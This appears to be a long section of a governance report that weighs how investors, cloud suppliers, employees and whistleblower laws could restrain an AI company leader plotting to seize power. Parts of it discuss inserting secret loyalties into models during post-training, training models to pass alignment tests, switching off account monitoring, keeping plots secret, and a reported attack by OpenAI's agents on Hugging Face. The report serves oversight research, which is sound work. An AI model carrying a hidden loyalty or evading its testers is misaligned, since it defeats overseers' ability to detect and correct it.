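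A company can protect itself from investors without making its chief executive impossible to remove. Anthropic partly does so by giving the founders most of the general votes and letting the trust choose most of the board. At Meta, the shares that protect the company from investors also protect the chief executive from removal. Fan and Nguyen, two law professors who studied governance at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, want the law to require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board. A legal requirement would stop founders from abolishing the committee when it became inconvenient. But unless the law also specified who chose its members, a controlling shareholder could fill it with people who would never vote against him.

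## Weighing the leverage of investors and cloud suppliers

People who have no say in choosing a company's directors may still have some hold over its chief executive. They may own shares, have promised money that they haven't paid yet, run the data centres that the company rents, or hold a licence to its models. An assessor should ask how soon each of them could stop a leader who was trying to seize power. For the two companies that rent most of their computers, the answers look like this:

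| Leverage | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Not at all, because suppliers' shares carry no general vote | Not at all, because the foundation appoints the directors |
| Money still to be paid | Not for years, because Anthropic already has so much cash | Months at best, when OpenAI next has to raise money |
| Computing capacity | Days if a supplier breaks its contract, months if it doesn't, and other suppliers would remain | Much the same |
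| A licence to the models | Not at all, although cloud companies that resell the models could hurt sales within months | Not at all, although Microsoft's licence makes exclusive access harder |

### Anthropic's cash and its bills

Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before its listing, by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expects to keep another $117 billion from the listing and a private sale of shares to seven technology companies. That would bring the total to nearly $250 billion. Investors who lose confidence in Dario Amodei can sell their shares, but the buyers would pay them, and Anthropic would keep the money it raised.

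The investors who still owe Anthropic money don't have much to withhold. Google has promised up to $10 billion more, Amazon up to $15 billion, and the chipmaker AMD up to $2.5 billion. Together, these sums equal about a ninth of Anthropic's cash.

Anthropic's commitments of about $900 billion are much larger, although IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that some payments are almost two decades away. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* totals the deals Anthropic had named by October at about $800 billion. That sum mixes minimum payments with upper limits and estimates, so Anthropic doesn't owe all of it.

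When Anthropic's payments fall due matters more than their total for judging who could stop its leader. About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. Anthropic earned $17 billion in the third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. A year at that pace would bring in $68 billion, which would almost cover those payments but not salaries and other costs. Later years will be more expensive. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. Even with no revenue, Anthropic has enough cash to cover payments at that rate for 2.4 years. Investors who refused to give Amodei more money would therefore have to wait a long time before the company ran out.

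### Suppliers who are also lenders and shareholders

Anthropic's main suppliers have several roles at once:

| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to pay | The supplier's other roles | Who can end the contract early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion in rent for chips, on five-year leases | Lender and shareholder | Neither side, except after a default |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion by July 2033 | Shareholder, reseller and rival | Anthropic, if Google seriously breaches it |
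| Amazon | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | Shareholder, lender, reseller and rival | Anthropic, if Amazon seriously breaches it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion by May 2033 | Shareholder, reseller and rival | Anthropic, if Microsoft seriously breaches it or doesn't deliver |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion by 2029 | Rival, through xAI | Either side, at 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

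After the listing, Google owned 13.4% of Anthropic's stock and Amazon 14.6%. According to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026), their agreements cap these stakes at 14.99% and 12%, but each investor can waive its own cap. Since their shares carry no votes on general matters, a larger stake would mostly give them more of the profits.

Broadcom has a more unusual position. It helps Google design its AI chips, called TPUs, and leases equipment built around them to Anthropic. It has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion towards the rent, and it bought about $1 billion of stock at the listing. Dina (2026), in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*, reports that if Anthropic misses certain payments or breaks certain terms, much of its rent could fall due at once, and Anthropic could use only a limited part of the loan to pay it. This might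 let Broadcom bring the company down in days, but only if Anthropic defaulted first, and a leader with nearly $250 billion could keep paying the rent.

Broadcom's credit has been more useful to Anthropic than its votes or threats. Before the listing, lenders wanted 4.75% to 5% interest on $31 billion of debt backed by Broadcom, and 8.75% to 9% on $4.6 billion backed by Anthropic alone, according to Semafor's *Anthropic needs a co-signer*. Without Broadcom's backing, the $31 billion would have cost about four percentage points more, or an extra $1.2 billion a year, which Anthropic could now easily afford.

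Broadcom would also suffer if Anthropic collapsed. Dünya's *Broadcom çipi satacak, finansmanını da sağlayacak* puts Broadcom's possible liability under lease guarantees at about $29 billion. If the customer stops paying, Broadcom can take over a lease in some circumstances or arrange for someone else to buy the equipment, but it would probably prefer to help a troubled Anthropic survive.

The cloud companies have another source of leverage over Anthropic because they sell its models to their own customers. Financial Express reports that these sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might promote their own models instead. Losing those sales would hurt Anthropic within months, but it wouldn't stop anyone inside the company from using its models.

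### Renting computers from Musk

One of Anthropic's data-centre suppliers is SpaceX, a direct competitor led by Elon Musk, who is himself one of the AI company leaders this report considers. SpaceX rents Anthropic data-centre capacity equipped with Nvidia chips. Anthropic expects to have all of that capacity by December 2026 and will then pay about $3.1 billion a month for it.

Neither company can cancel during the initial periods, one of which ends in January 2027 and the other in March. After each ends, either company can leave with 90 days' notice, so Musk could lawfully stop serving Anthropic at some point between about April and June 2027. Of the suppliers in the table, his company has the clearest right to leave without proving that Anthropic did anything wrong.

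That makes Musk a poor check on Amodei. If he suspected Amodei of plotting to take over a country, he could cut off the computers, but he could also do it to help Grok or to demand a better price. Outsiders would find it hard to tell what his motive was. Amodei can use the same clause to escape Musk's influence if he finds computing capacity elsewhere.

SpaceX would have a financial reason to avoid a sudden break, because it would give up $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year, unless it found another tenant or used the machines itself. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) notes that SpaceX sold about $75 billion of stock in June, so it also has public shareholders to consider. But a company that trains its own models can always use more computers, so Musk might mind the loss less than an ordinary landlord would.

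### What Microsoft can do to OpenAI

Microsoft is OpenAI's main supplier of computing power and a large shareholder. Microsoft (2025) announced in October that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of its Azure cloud services. Microsoft also gave up the right to be offered OpenAI's new computing contracts first.

The two companies changed the terms again in April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner and normally gets new products first, but OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total. These payments no longer depend on whether OpenAI reaches AGI. Verdict's *Microsoft, OpenAI revise partnership to end exclusive AI model rights* explains that the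 old agreement would have let OpenAI stop paying once it reached AGI.

Microsoft can't use its shares to dismiss Sam Altman or its licence to stop him from running a model. But the licence could make a secret plan harder to carry out. If Microsoft has a copy of a model, Altman doesn't have exclusive access to it, and Microsoft's engineers could test it for a hidden loyalty.

How much this helps depends on which models Microsoft receives. A licence that covers only products on sale won't help anyone find a model that an executive keeps for himself. Under the 2025 terms, Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's confidential research, including models meant only for internal use, until 2030 or until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI, whichever came first. Microsoft didn't mention those research rights when it announced the new terms. An assessor could ask whether Microsoft received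 the unreleased GPT-6.1 Astra.

Microsoft could also stop supplying computers, but OpenAI has more and more alternatives. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) notes that OpenAI already had contracts with Amazon's and Google's clouds before April. Oracle is helping to pay for OpenAI's Stargate data centres, and Broadcom is designing a chip for it. Amazon has paid the full $50 billion for a stake of roughly 5%, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which relays a Financial Times report. Amazon can therefore no longer threaten to withhold that money.

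OpenAI is likely to need investors again sooner than Anthropic, because it has not yet listed its shares. New investors could refuse to invest unless the company accepted stronger controls on its chief executive. But they would have to ask for those controls before they had evidence of a plot, and other investors might offer the same money without conditions.

### Why suppliers rarely restrain leaders

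A supplier could switch off a company's machines within minutes, whatever the contract allows. If it had evidence of a planned coup, it might well do so and deal with any claim for damages later. Cloud contracts usually let the supplier suspend a customer who breaks its usage rules. An assessor should find out whether a company has negotiated these clauses away.

The harder problem is getting the evidence. A cloud company can see how many machines a customer uses, how much power they draw and how much data leaves the building, but it usually can't see why someone is running a model. Anthropic's investors don't know much more. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of the company's computing costs in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. Anthropic treats all its computers as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it allocates them. A secret project could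 therefore pass for ordinary research without making the bill look unusual.

Outsiders will soon see even less of what happens inside some of Anthropic's data centres. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners will provide the property and power and operate the buildings, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment separately. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* explains that Anthropic wants to depend less on suppliers who compete with it. That is a sensible business reason, but the plan also means that fewer outsiders could cut off the company's computing capacity.

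Even a supplier that discovered a plot might not be able to stop it alone. Anthropic has software that spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. If Google provided a quarter of Anthropic's computing capacity and switched it all off, a chief executive using 1% of the original total for a private project could keep the whole project running by moving it to other machines and serving fewer customers. To stop the project, the suppliers would have to act together or know which machines it was using.

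Cloud suppliers would also lose money by cutting off an AI company. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). Google's stake in Anthropic was worth about $147 billion at the listing price. If cutting Anthropic off halved that price, Google would lose about $73 billion on paper, nearly two-thirds of the minimum that Anthropic has promised to pay it over seven years.

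Some suppliers have borrowed so much to build for AI companies that they can hardly afford to lose one as a customer. *Who Pays for the AI Buildout?* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Oracle borrowed $46 billion in its last financial year, more than the $32 billion in cash its business produced. Oracle was building to fulfil contracts worth $638 billion, and large AI customers accounted for much of the recent growth in that total. Lenders can sometimes control the companies that borrow from them, but here the supplier is the borrower, and it needs its customers to keep paying.

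In ordinary times, the terms of these investments give leaders a reason to move faster. Google can postpone some of its remaining investment if Anthropic misses revenue targets, and Amazon's money becomes available as Amazon and Anthropic reach milestones for computing capacity. Stopping work to let inspectors examine a suspicious model would make a leader more likely to miss these targets.

A pause also costs money because the company must keep paying its suppliers. According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, Anthropic told investors in an early prospectus that it had to pay about 80% of what it owed six partners whether or not it used the computers. If the same share applies to the $70.7 billion due in the first year, idle machines would cost it more than $1 billion a week. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's business plan depends on AI that improves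 AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Investors who bought shares on that basis are unlikely to ask it to slow down.

They would still have good reasons to oppose a coup. A failed one could destroy the company, and a successful one would leave their property at the mercy of a single person. But they would probably learn of the coup late, and most of them could do little except warn the directors or the government.

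Microsoft helped to bring Altman back as OpenAI's CEO in November 2023, so a supplier's leverage can protect a leader as well as restrain him. But the board hadn't accused Altman of planning a coup, and a supplier might not protect a leader who faced that accusation.

Suppliers would be more useful in helping a board enforce its decision. A contract could require the cloud company, once the directors dismiss a chief executive, to follow their instructions, freeze the accounts he controls and preserve his records. The supplier could act the same day because it wouldn't need to decide for itself whether there was a plot. This would work only if the directors already knew which suppliers to call and the chief executive couldn't change the instructions first.

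### Google and Meta need outsiders less

Companies that can fund AI with money from an older business are harder to restrain than those that need new capital. Zinner makes the same distinction. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising and run their own data centres, so both could keep training models even if every AI investor stopped investing.

Google is especially independent because it also designs its own chips. It still needs TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture them, and Broadcom to help turn its designs into chips that TSMC can make. Either company could delay the next generation, but neither could normally switch off chips already in Google's data centres. Refusing to supply new chips would hurt Google over months or years, so a leader who already had the model he wanted could carry on with the existing ones.

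Google's chief executive still answers to Larry Page and Sergey Brin. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls the votes, the advertising money and the data centres, so neither investors nor suppliers could stop him quickly. By this measure he is the least restrained of the five companies' leaders, whatever his intentions. Musk comes close, because SpaceX owns data centres and has money from its listing, but it also earns income from Anthropic, a customer he could lose.

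This doesn't make Zuckerberg the most likely person to seize power, because Meta would also need a sufficiently strong model. An assessor has to judge separately whether it would have one.

### The cloud owner as a candidate

A supplier strong enough to control an AI company's leader might end up controlling the company itself. Anthropic raised a milder version of this worry in its prospectus, warning that the interests of Amazon, Google and Microsoft "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

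Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has the strongest position of this kind on paper. Under the 2025 terms, Microsoft's rights covered the weights of OpenAI's models and the code for fine-tuning them (training them further). Someone with both could make a version that favoured him and put it into software that governments already use. He wouldn't need Altman's help, and OpenAI's safeguards might not catch it. Microsoft also has people who know how to train frontier models, since *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that it is building its own.

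Nadella would face most of the obstacles that any other company leader would. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so its board could dismiss him more easily than Meta's could dismiss Zuckerberg. But an assessor who looks only at the company that trained a model would overlook him.

Amazon's and Google's leaders have a different advantage. Amazon owns parts of both Anthropic and OpenAI and supplies computing power to both. Google owns part of Anthropic, supplies both companies and trains its own models. If either Anthropic or OpenAI ran short of money, Amazon or Google could offer to rescue it in exchange for votes, access to its model weights or a say over who gets the best models. Anthropic's cash makes this unlikely for now, but it would become more plausible if revenue fell while annual bills grew past $100 billion.

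A cloud company also controls the physical machines, so its staff might try to steal an AI company's model weights from them, although encryption and the AI company's own security would make this difficult. If the AI company found out, it would probably leave, and the cloud company would lose both the customer and the value of its stake.

Using several suppliers protects an AI company against all of these threats, because no supplier can dictate terms while others want the company's business. It also makes each supplier less able to stop a dangerous chief executive. If the board can dismiss the company's leader, adding suppliers makes the company safer from a cloud owner with little added risk, but if the leader controls the board, it removes one of the few remaining outside restraints on the leader.

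## Weighing what employees can see, refuse and report

A cloud supplier usually can't tell why an AI company is running a model, but some of the company's employees can. A leader who wanted to misuse a model has so far needed employees to build it, to operate the computers and security systems around it, and to keep quiet if they find out what he is doing.

Silence is the hardest to obtain, because one person can break it. If n people know about a plot and each independently has a probability p of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 5%, that chance is 23% if five people know and 92% if fifty do. A careful leader would lower these odds by picking loyalists, but would still want to involve as few people as possible.

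Employees have to notice a leader's plot to seize power before they can report it, quit over it or refuse to help. An assessor should check each of these abilities separately, because an employee may have one but lack the others.

### Noticing

Most employees see only a small part of what their company does. A researcher in pretraining, the first stage of training, could work for years without seeing the post-training data, where Banerjee and Aarne expect a plotter to hide a loyalty.

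Companies have legitimate reasons to keep teams apart, such as protecting trade secrets and model weights. Because of this separation, the most useful witnesses are likely to be employees who run training jobs, guard the weights or review how staff use internal models. An assessor should ask whether these employees can also see what executives do.

### Refusing

In late July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, employees of several frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". An early copy had 1,171 signers, and a week later Gottheimer (2026) put the number above 1,300 in *STATEMENT*.

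Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn employee counts, that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed the open letter, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. He found xAI conspicuously absent. *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), shows that 267 of the first 1,134 signers withheld their names, although the letter accused no employer of anything.

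Some of the companies' leaders signed the letter, so it was hardly aimed at them. Dario Amodei, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan and Christopher Olah signed, and those four are enough to direct the founders' special share at Anthropic. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed. According to CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), Anthropic welcomed the agreement, and OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to government-led work. Meta declined to comment, and Google had not yet replied.

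The letter gave politicians a proposal to endorse and showed company leaders that many of their senior staff wanted a way to slow down. In November, OpenAI proposed one possible measure of the pace, based on how well its models predict text after pretraining, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused, because the attack on Hugging Face alarmed the same people at the same time.

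The signers did not threaten to stop work, make demands about who should control the models, or ask any company to slow down immediately. The letter is good evidence that many employees will state a concern publicly when their leaders share it. It is much weaker evidence of whether they would refuse an order from those leaders.

Loyalty to a founder could make employees less willing to refuse. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board brought Altman back. A leader would probably also disguise a plot, perhaps by telling a few trusted engineers that he needed special access to stop a reckless competitor or a foreign government. Employees who already fear that competitor could believe him.

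### Leaving

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had signed the letter, resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that his posts about his resignation drew more than 125 million views. He accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

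Coxon warned about where the race was heading but did not claim to have uncovered wrongdoing. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but expected that pressure would make companies cut corners. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help staff justify pushing ahead.

At least one senior colleague, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. This is encouraging because staff who criticise their company openly may also be willing to question its chief executive. But agreeing with a general warning takes much less courage than accusing a named person of plotting.

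The resignation attracted a lot of attention but had little immediate effect on policy. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes growing pressure on Congress afterwards. The Speaker of the House replied that legislation couldn't be rushed, and President Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a hoax. The researcher had been at Anthropic for four months, and the company completed its record stock market listing ten weeks after the resignation.

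A single resignation is an even weaker check on a secret plot. The person who leaves loses access to the evidence, and the colleagues who stay are probably more willing to go along with the leader. Resignations hurt the leader only if many people leave together, if the few who leave can't be replaced, or if someone reports what they saw.

### Reporting

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, protects some AI employees who report dangers. It adds to a California law that protects employees in any industry who report illegal conduct. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further, but Congress hasn't passed it.

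| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Any employee | Anything they reasonably believe breaks the law | A government agency, a superior or a colleague who can investigate |
| SB 53 | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a similarly protected colleague who can investigate |
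| Grassley's bill | Current and former employees and contractors | A substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a violation of federal law on AI | The company or the federal government |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model would also have to give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

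SB 53's catastrophic-risk provision leaves out some of the conduct that matters most here. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a cyberattack or murder does not count if a human directs the model to commit it, however many people it harms. The provision therefore covers an attack less clearly the more closely a chief executive supervises it. A lawyer could argue that a secretly loyal model evades its users' control, but an employee who relied on that argument would risk a court disagreeing.

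The general law fills part of this gap, because an order to hack a government is already a crime, and an employee who reported it to the police would have protection. But a leader can do much of the preparation legally. He would not necessarily break a law by keeping a helpful-only model for himself, switching off the monitoring of his account, or rewriting the model specification to favour him in a dispute. By the time he does something clearly illegal, it may be too late to stop him.

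An employee might still find a legal breach to report. SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage those risks, and requires them to follow their own published safety frameworks. If a framework promised that two people would approve every use of a dangerous model, an executive who bypassed that rule would put the company in breach. Detailed public promises therefore make employees safer and also inform outsiders.

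#### Who receives the report

The bill the California Legislature passed requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. This could get evidence against a chief executive to the board without going through him. But LawAI notes that nothing explicitly stops a company from trying to identify the employee, who may be one of only a few people who knew the facts.

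SB 53 does not explicitly protect someone who goes to the press. Its list of people who can receive protected reports also omits outside evaluators, so an employee who confides in an embedded evaluator may be unprotected unless the company promises protection. The law does not protect the evaluators themselves, and it generally excludes contractors, whom companies often use to test models. San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* criticizes the law's fine print for leaving out many jobs.

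If the company punishes a protected employee, the employee can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. This rule is useful because motives are hard to establish. The $10,000 fine for retaliation is trivial for a frontier company, so the threat of a lawsuit matters more.

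A report also needs a recipient who can act on it. LawAI says that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene over a catastrophic risk if nobody has broken the law. The federal government's AI testing centre had no permanent leader in November and had stopped publishing its research. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cites two former officials who said the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. An employee might hesitate to send the centre evidence about a chief executive who was close to the president.

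#### What Congress could change

Under Grassley's bill, employees wouldn't have to identify a broken law to be protected. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) consider this the bill's main strength, since many of the worst AI risks aren't yet illegal. An engineer could argue that an executive's unmonitored hacking model endangered national security even before the executive used it. The engineer would still have to show a specific danger, so a vague suspicion about the executive's ambitions probably wouldn't be enough.

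Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. He tried to speed up the original bill in late September, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

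Another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken California's existing protections. It would replace state safety laws for frontier AI with federal rules, according to the office of one of its sponsors, cited in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If Congress passed it, employees would need federal whistleblower protections at least as strong as those they lost.

### Money and silence

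A company can discourage reports without threatening to dismiss anyone. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

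SB 53 now forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, but it can't remove the financial reason for keeping quiet. An employee whose savings are mostly company shares would lose money if a report caused the price to fall, even if the company never retaliated. An employee who is worried about a house purchase may therefore keep quiet, just as a loyal one might.

Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have started to vest, so he no longer gained from a rise in the company's value. He still had shares in OpenAI, and in November he pledged to donate his equity, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195*. Someone with ten years of shares and a family to support would find his choice much harder. Anthropic's listing may eventually help, because employees who can sell their shares and invest elsewhere depend less on the company. An assessor should ask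 how much of their wealth staff can sell and whether the company can take any back when they leave.

### When a company needs fewer people

Automation reduces the number of employees a leader has to persuade. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This is the company's own count, and it doesn't measure how much of the thinking Claude did, since an engineer may spend a day deciding what a few lines should do.

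Anthropic reported in September that, by a broader measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so this is not an independent assessment, and people still supervised the work.

For now, this may give some employees more leverage. If a few people supervise work that once needed a large team, a leader can't easily lose them. That changes if the AI can carry on without supervision. If it does a share *a* of the research and a fraction *w* of the staff walk out, the company keeps *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*) of its research capacity. A walkout by 90% of staff would leave 10% of the capacity if people did all the work, 33% if AI did 26% of it, and 95.5% if AI did 95%. The 33% figure is too high for Anthropic today, because a walkout would also remove most of the AI's supervisors.

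A secret project could become harder to expose long before that. If AI lets five engineers do the work of fifty, the chance that someone reports the project falls from 92% to 23%, by the earlier calculation. The leader can also give an objectionable task to a helpful-only model instead of a reluctant engineer. A company could preserve some of its employees' check on its leader by requiring people from several teams to review sensitive training runs, even when it no longer needs them to do the work.

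## Comparing chief executives with small groups of researchers

The employees who could expose a chief executive's plot to seize power could also plot to seize it themselves. Researchers who train a model know it better than the chief executive does, and the staff who guard its weights can open files he has never seen. The entries below compare four candidates for the most likely insider threat, based on rough judgements about a typical frontier company.

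| | Chief executive alone | Group around the chief executive | Group in post-training or safety testing | Lone security or infrastructure employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can overrule almost anyone | The same, plus direct control of departments | Only over its own work | Almost none |
| Technical skill | Often too little to alter a model | Enough, if it includes the right department heads | The most | High for computer systems, usually lower for training |
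| Access | Can demand it, but has to ask | Already has most of it | Training data and code, or the tests | Machines, weights and logs |
| Cover for unusual requests | Good, because he can cite business or security | Very good, because members can vouch for one another | Good for daily work, poor outside it | Good for maintenance, poor for a training run |
| Ability to use power afterwards | High | High while the group stays united | Low without a patron | Very low |

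Researchers are the people best able to make a model disloyal, but they would find it hardest to gain power by doing so. A researcher could rely on the company to sell his secretly loyal model to governments, since the company would want to sell it anyway. But he has no public standing for the model to build on, and people would wonder why ministers kept taking advice from an unknown engineer. He would probably need a patron, such as a politician, a foreign government or his own chief executive. Banerjee and Aarne note that insider threats overlap with threats from states, because foreign intelligence services recruit company staff.

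On the other hand, a company has one chief executive and many researchers. If 200 researchers could tamper with a model, and each was 200 times less likely to try than the chief executive, an attempt would be about as likely to come from the researchers as from the chief executive.

### Researchers who can see the tests

Filan asked Davidson on AXRP whether a company's head of alignment would be in an excellent position to plot a coup. Davidson said he had been thinking of post-training staff, who could add an unrecorded final stage to training and use it to insert a loyalty into the model.

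Alignment researchers would then run the tests that might reveal the loyalty. The strongest group of plotters would therefore include people from both teams, so that those meant to detect the loyalty would help hide it. A group of only testers would be weaker, because it could approve a disloyal model but might not be able to make one.

If the plotters can read the testing code, they can train the model to pass without the testers' help, which is why Davidson wants to separate the training and testing teams. If they can't see the tests, they have to guess what is in them or recruit a tester, who might refuse and report them.

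### Why executives deserve particular scrutiny

Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely to tamper with a frontier model and insiders moderately likely. They think the threat of prosecution deters some employees, but that knowing the company's systems improves an employee's chance of success. The US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies if a foreign government is involved. Other tampering would probably fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no court case that tests whether it covers employees who use their legitimate access to subvert a model. That uncertainty would help a chief executive most, because he can have legitimate access to almost everything.

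They argue that executives "warrant particular scrutiny" among insiders. Executives have more power than other employees to override the company's controls, and if AI suddenly became much more capable, they might face unprecedented temptation or pressure to subvert it.

They cite the blood-testing company Theranos, the energy company Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as precedents for power without accountability. Volkswagen's is the closest parallel, because its diesel cars detected official tests and ran more cleanly during them, much as a secretly loyal model might behave well for its testers. These cases suggest that a company can deceive outsiders for years even when some employees know something is wrong. But employees who tolerate a fraud may not tolerate a coup. And we know about these frauds because they failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often such secrets last.

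Banerjee and Aarne also worry about junior researchers and engineers, who work directly with training systems, data and weights and attract less attention than executives. A chief executive who asks for access to a training cluster can give a better excuse than an engineer could, but someone will probably remember the request. An engineer who uses the cluster every day rarely needs an excuse to log in, and nobody will remember it.

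### One plotter or several

In a footnote to his scenario for the AI Futures Project, Kastner says a small group is "maybe" more likely to seize power than one person, because a group has more ways into the company's systems and each person who joins is one fewer who might report the plot. He imagines a chief executive recruiting a few senior people, such as the chief security officer and the head of alignment, or a team of devoted junior staff. If employees were devoted enough to the chief executive, and he had sidelined the likely whistleblowers, the plotters might not have to hide much of their work.

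However, Kastner suggests that powerful AI could make human allies largely unnecessary. He also notes that many of today's most prominent authoritarian regimes appear to be the work of one person using "pawns" who knew little of the overall plan. This is weak evidence, because a group may seize power together before one member pushes the others out. The project's estimate of the danger also rises when it includes groups, but this doesn't show whether a group or an individual is more likely to seize power, because adding another way to seize power would raise any such estimate.

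A plan is harder to keep secret when more people know about it. If each member of the group, including the leader, has an independent 5% chance of exposing the plan, the risk of exposure is 5% for one person, about 23% for five and about 64% for twenty. If the 5% applies to each year and the plan has to stay secret for five years, these figures rise to about 23%, 72% and more than 99%.

A group's loyalty can matter more than its size. If each of twenty people has a 1% chance of exposing the plan, the chance that at least one does is 18%, compared with 23% for five people at 5% each. A founder surrounded by old friends might have a group that loyal, while researchers who often talk to colleagues at other companies might not. The calculation assumes that members decide independently, which may not be true. A close group may keep quiet together, but one person's doubts can also lead several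 others to come forward.

The calculation also leaves out outsiders who might notice the plot. Suppose five colleagues would each have a 20% chance of noticing and reporting it. If the leader doesn't recruit them, his chance of exposure, including his own 5%, is about 69%. If he recruits all five and each becomes only 5% likely to expose him, the chance falls to 26%. Recruiting someone therefore lowers his risk if they are more likely to expose him as a witness than as an accomplice, provided that asking them doesn't give him away. Recruiting someone who would never have noticed the plot adds to his risk.

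Skill can make a larger group worthwhile too. With invented figures for the chance that the technical work succeeds, the trade-off might look like this:

| People in the plot | Technical work succeeds | Nobody exposes it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 50% | 77% | 39% |
| 20 | 70% | 36% | 25% |

The group of five does best here because it has most of the skill the plot needs, and adding fifteen more people brings more risk than help.

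### How AI assistants shrink the group

A capable AI assistant changes this calculation by giving one person the skills of several. If it raises a lone plotter's chance of technical success from 10% to 50%, his overall chance, including the risk of exposure, is 47.5%. Four accomplices might raise the technical chance to 60%, but the added risk of exposure would reduce his overall chance to 46%.

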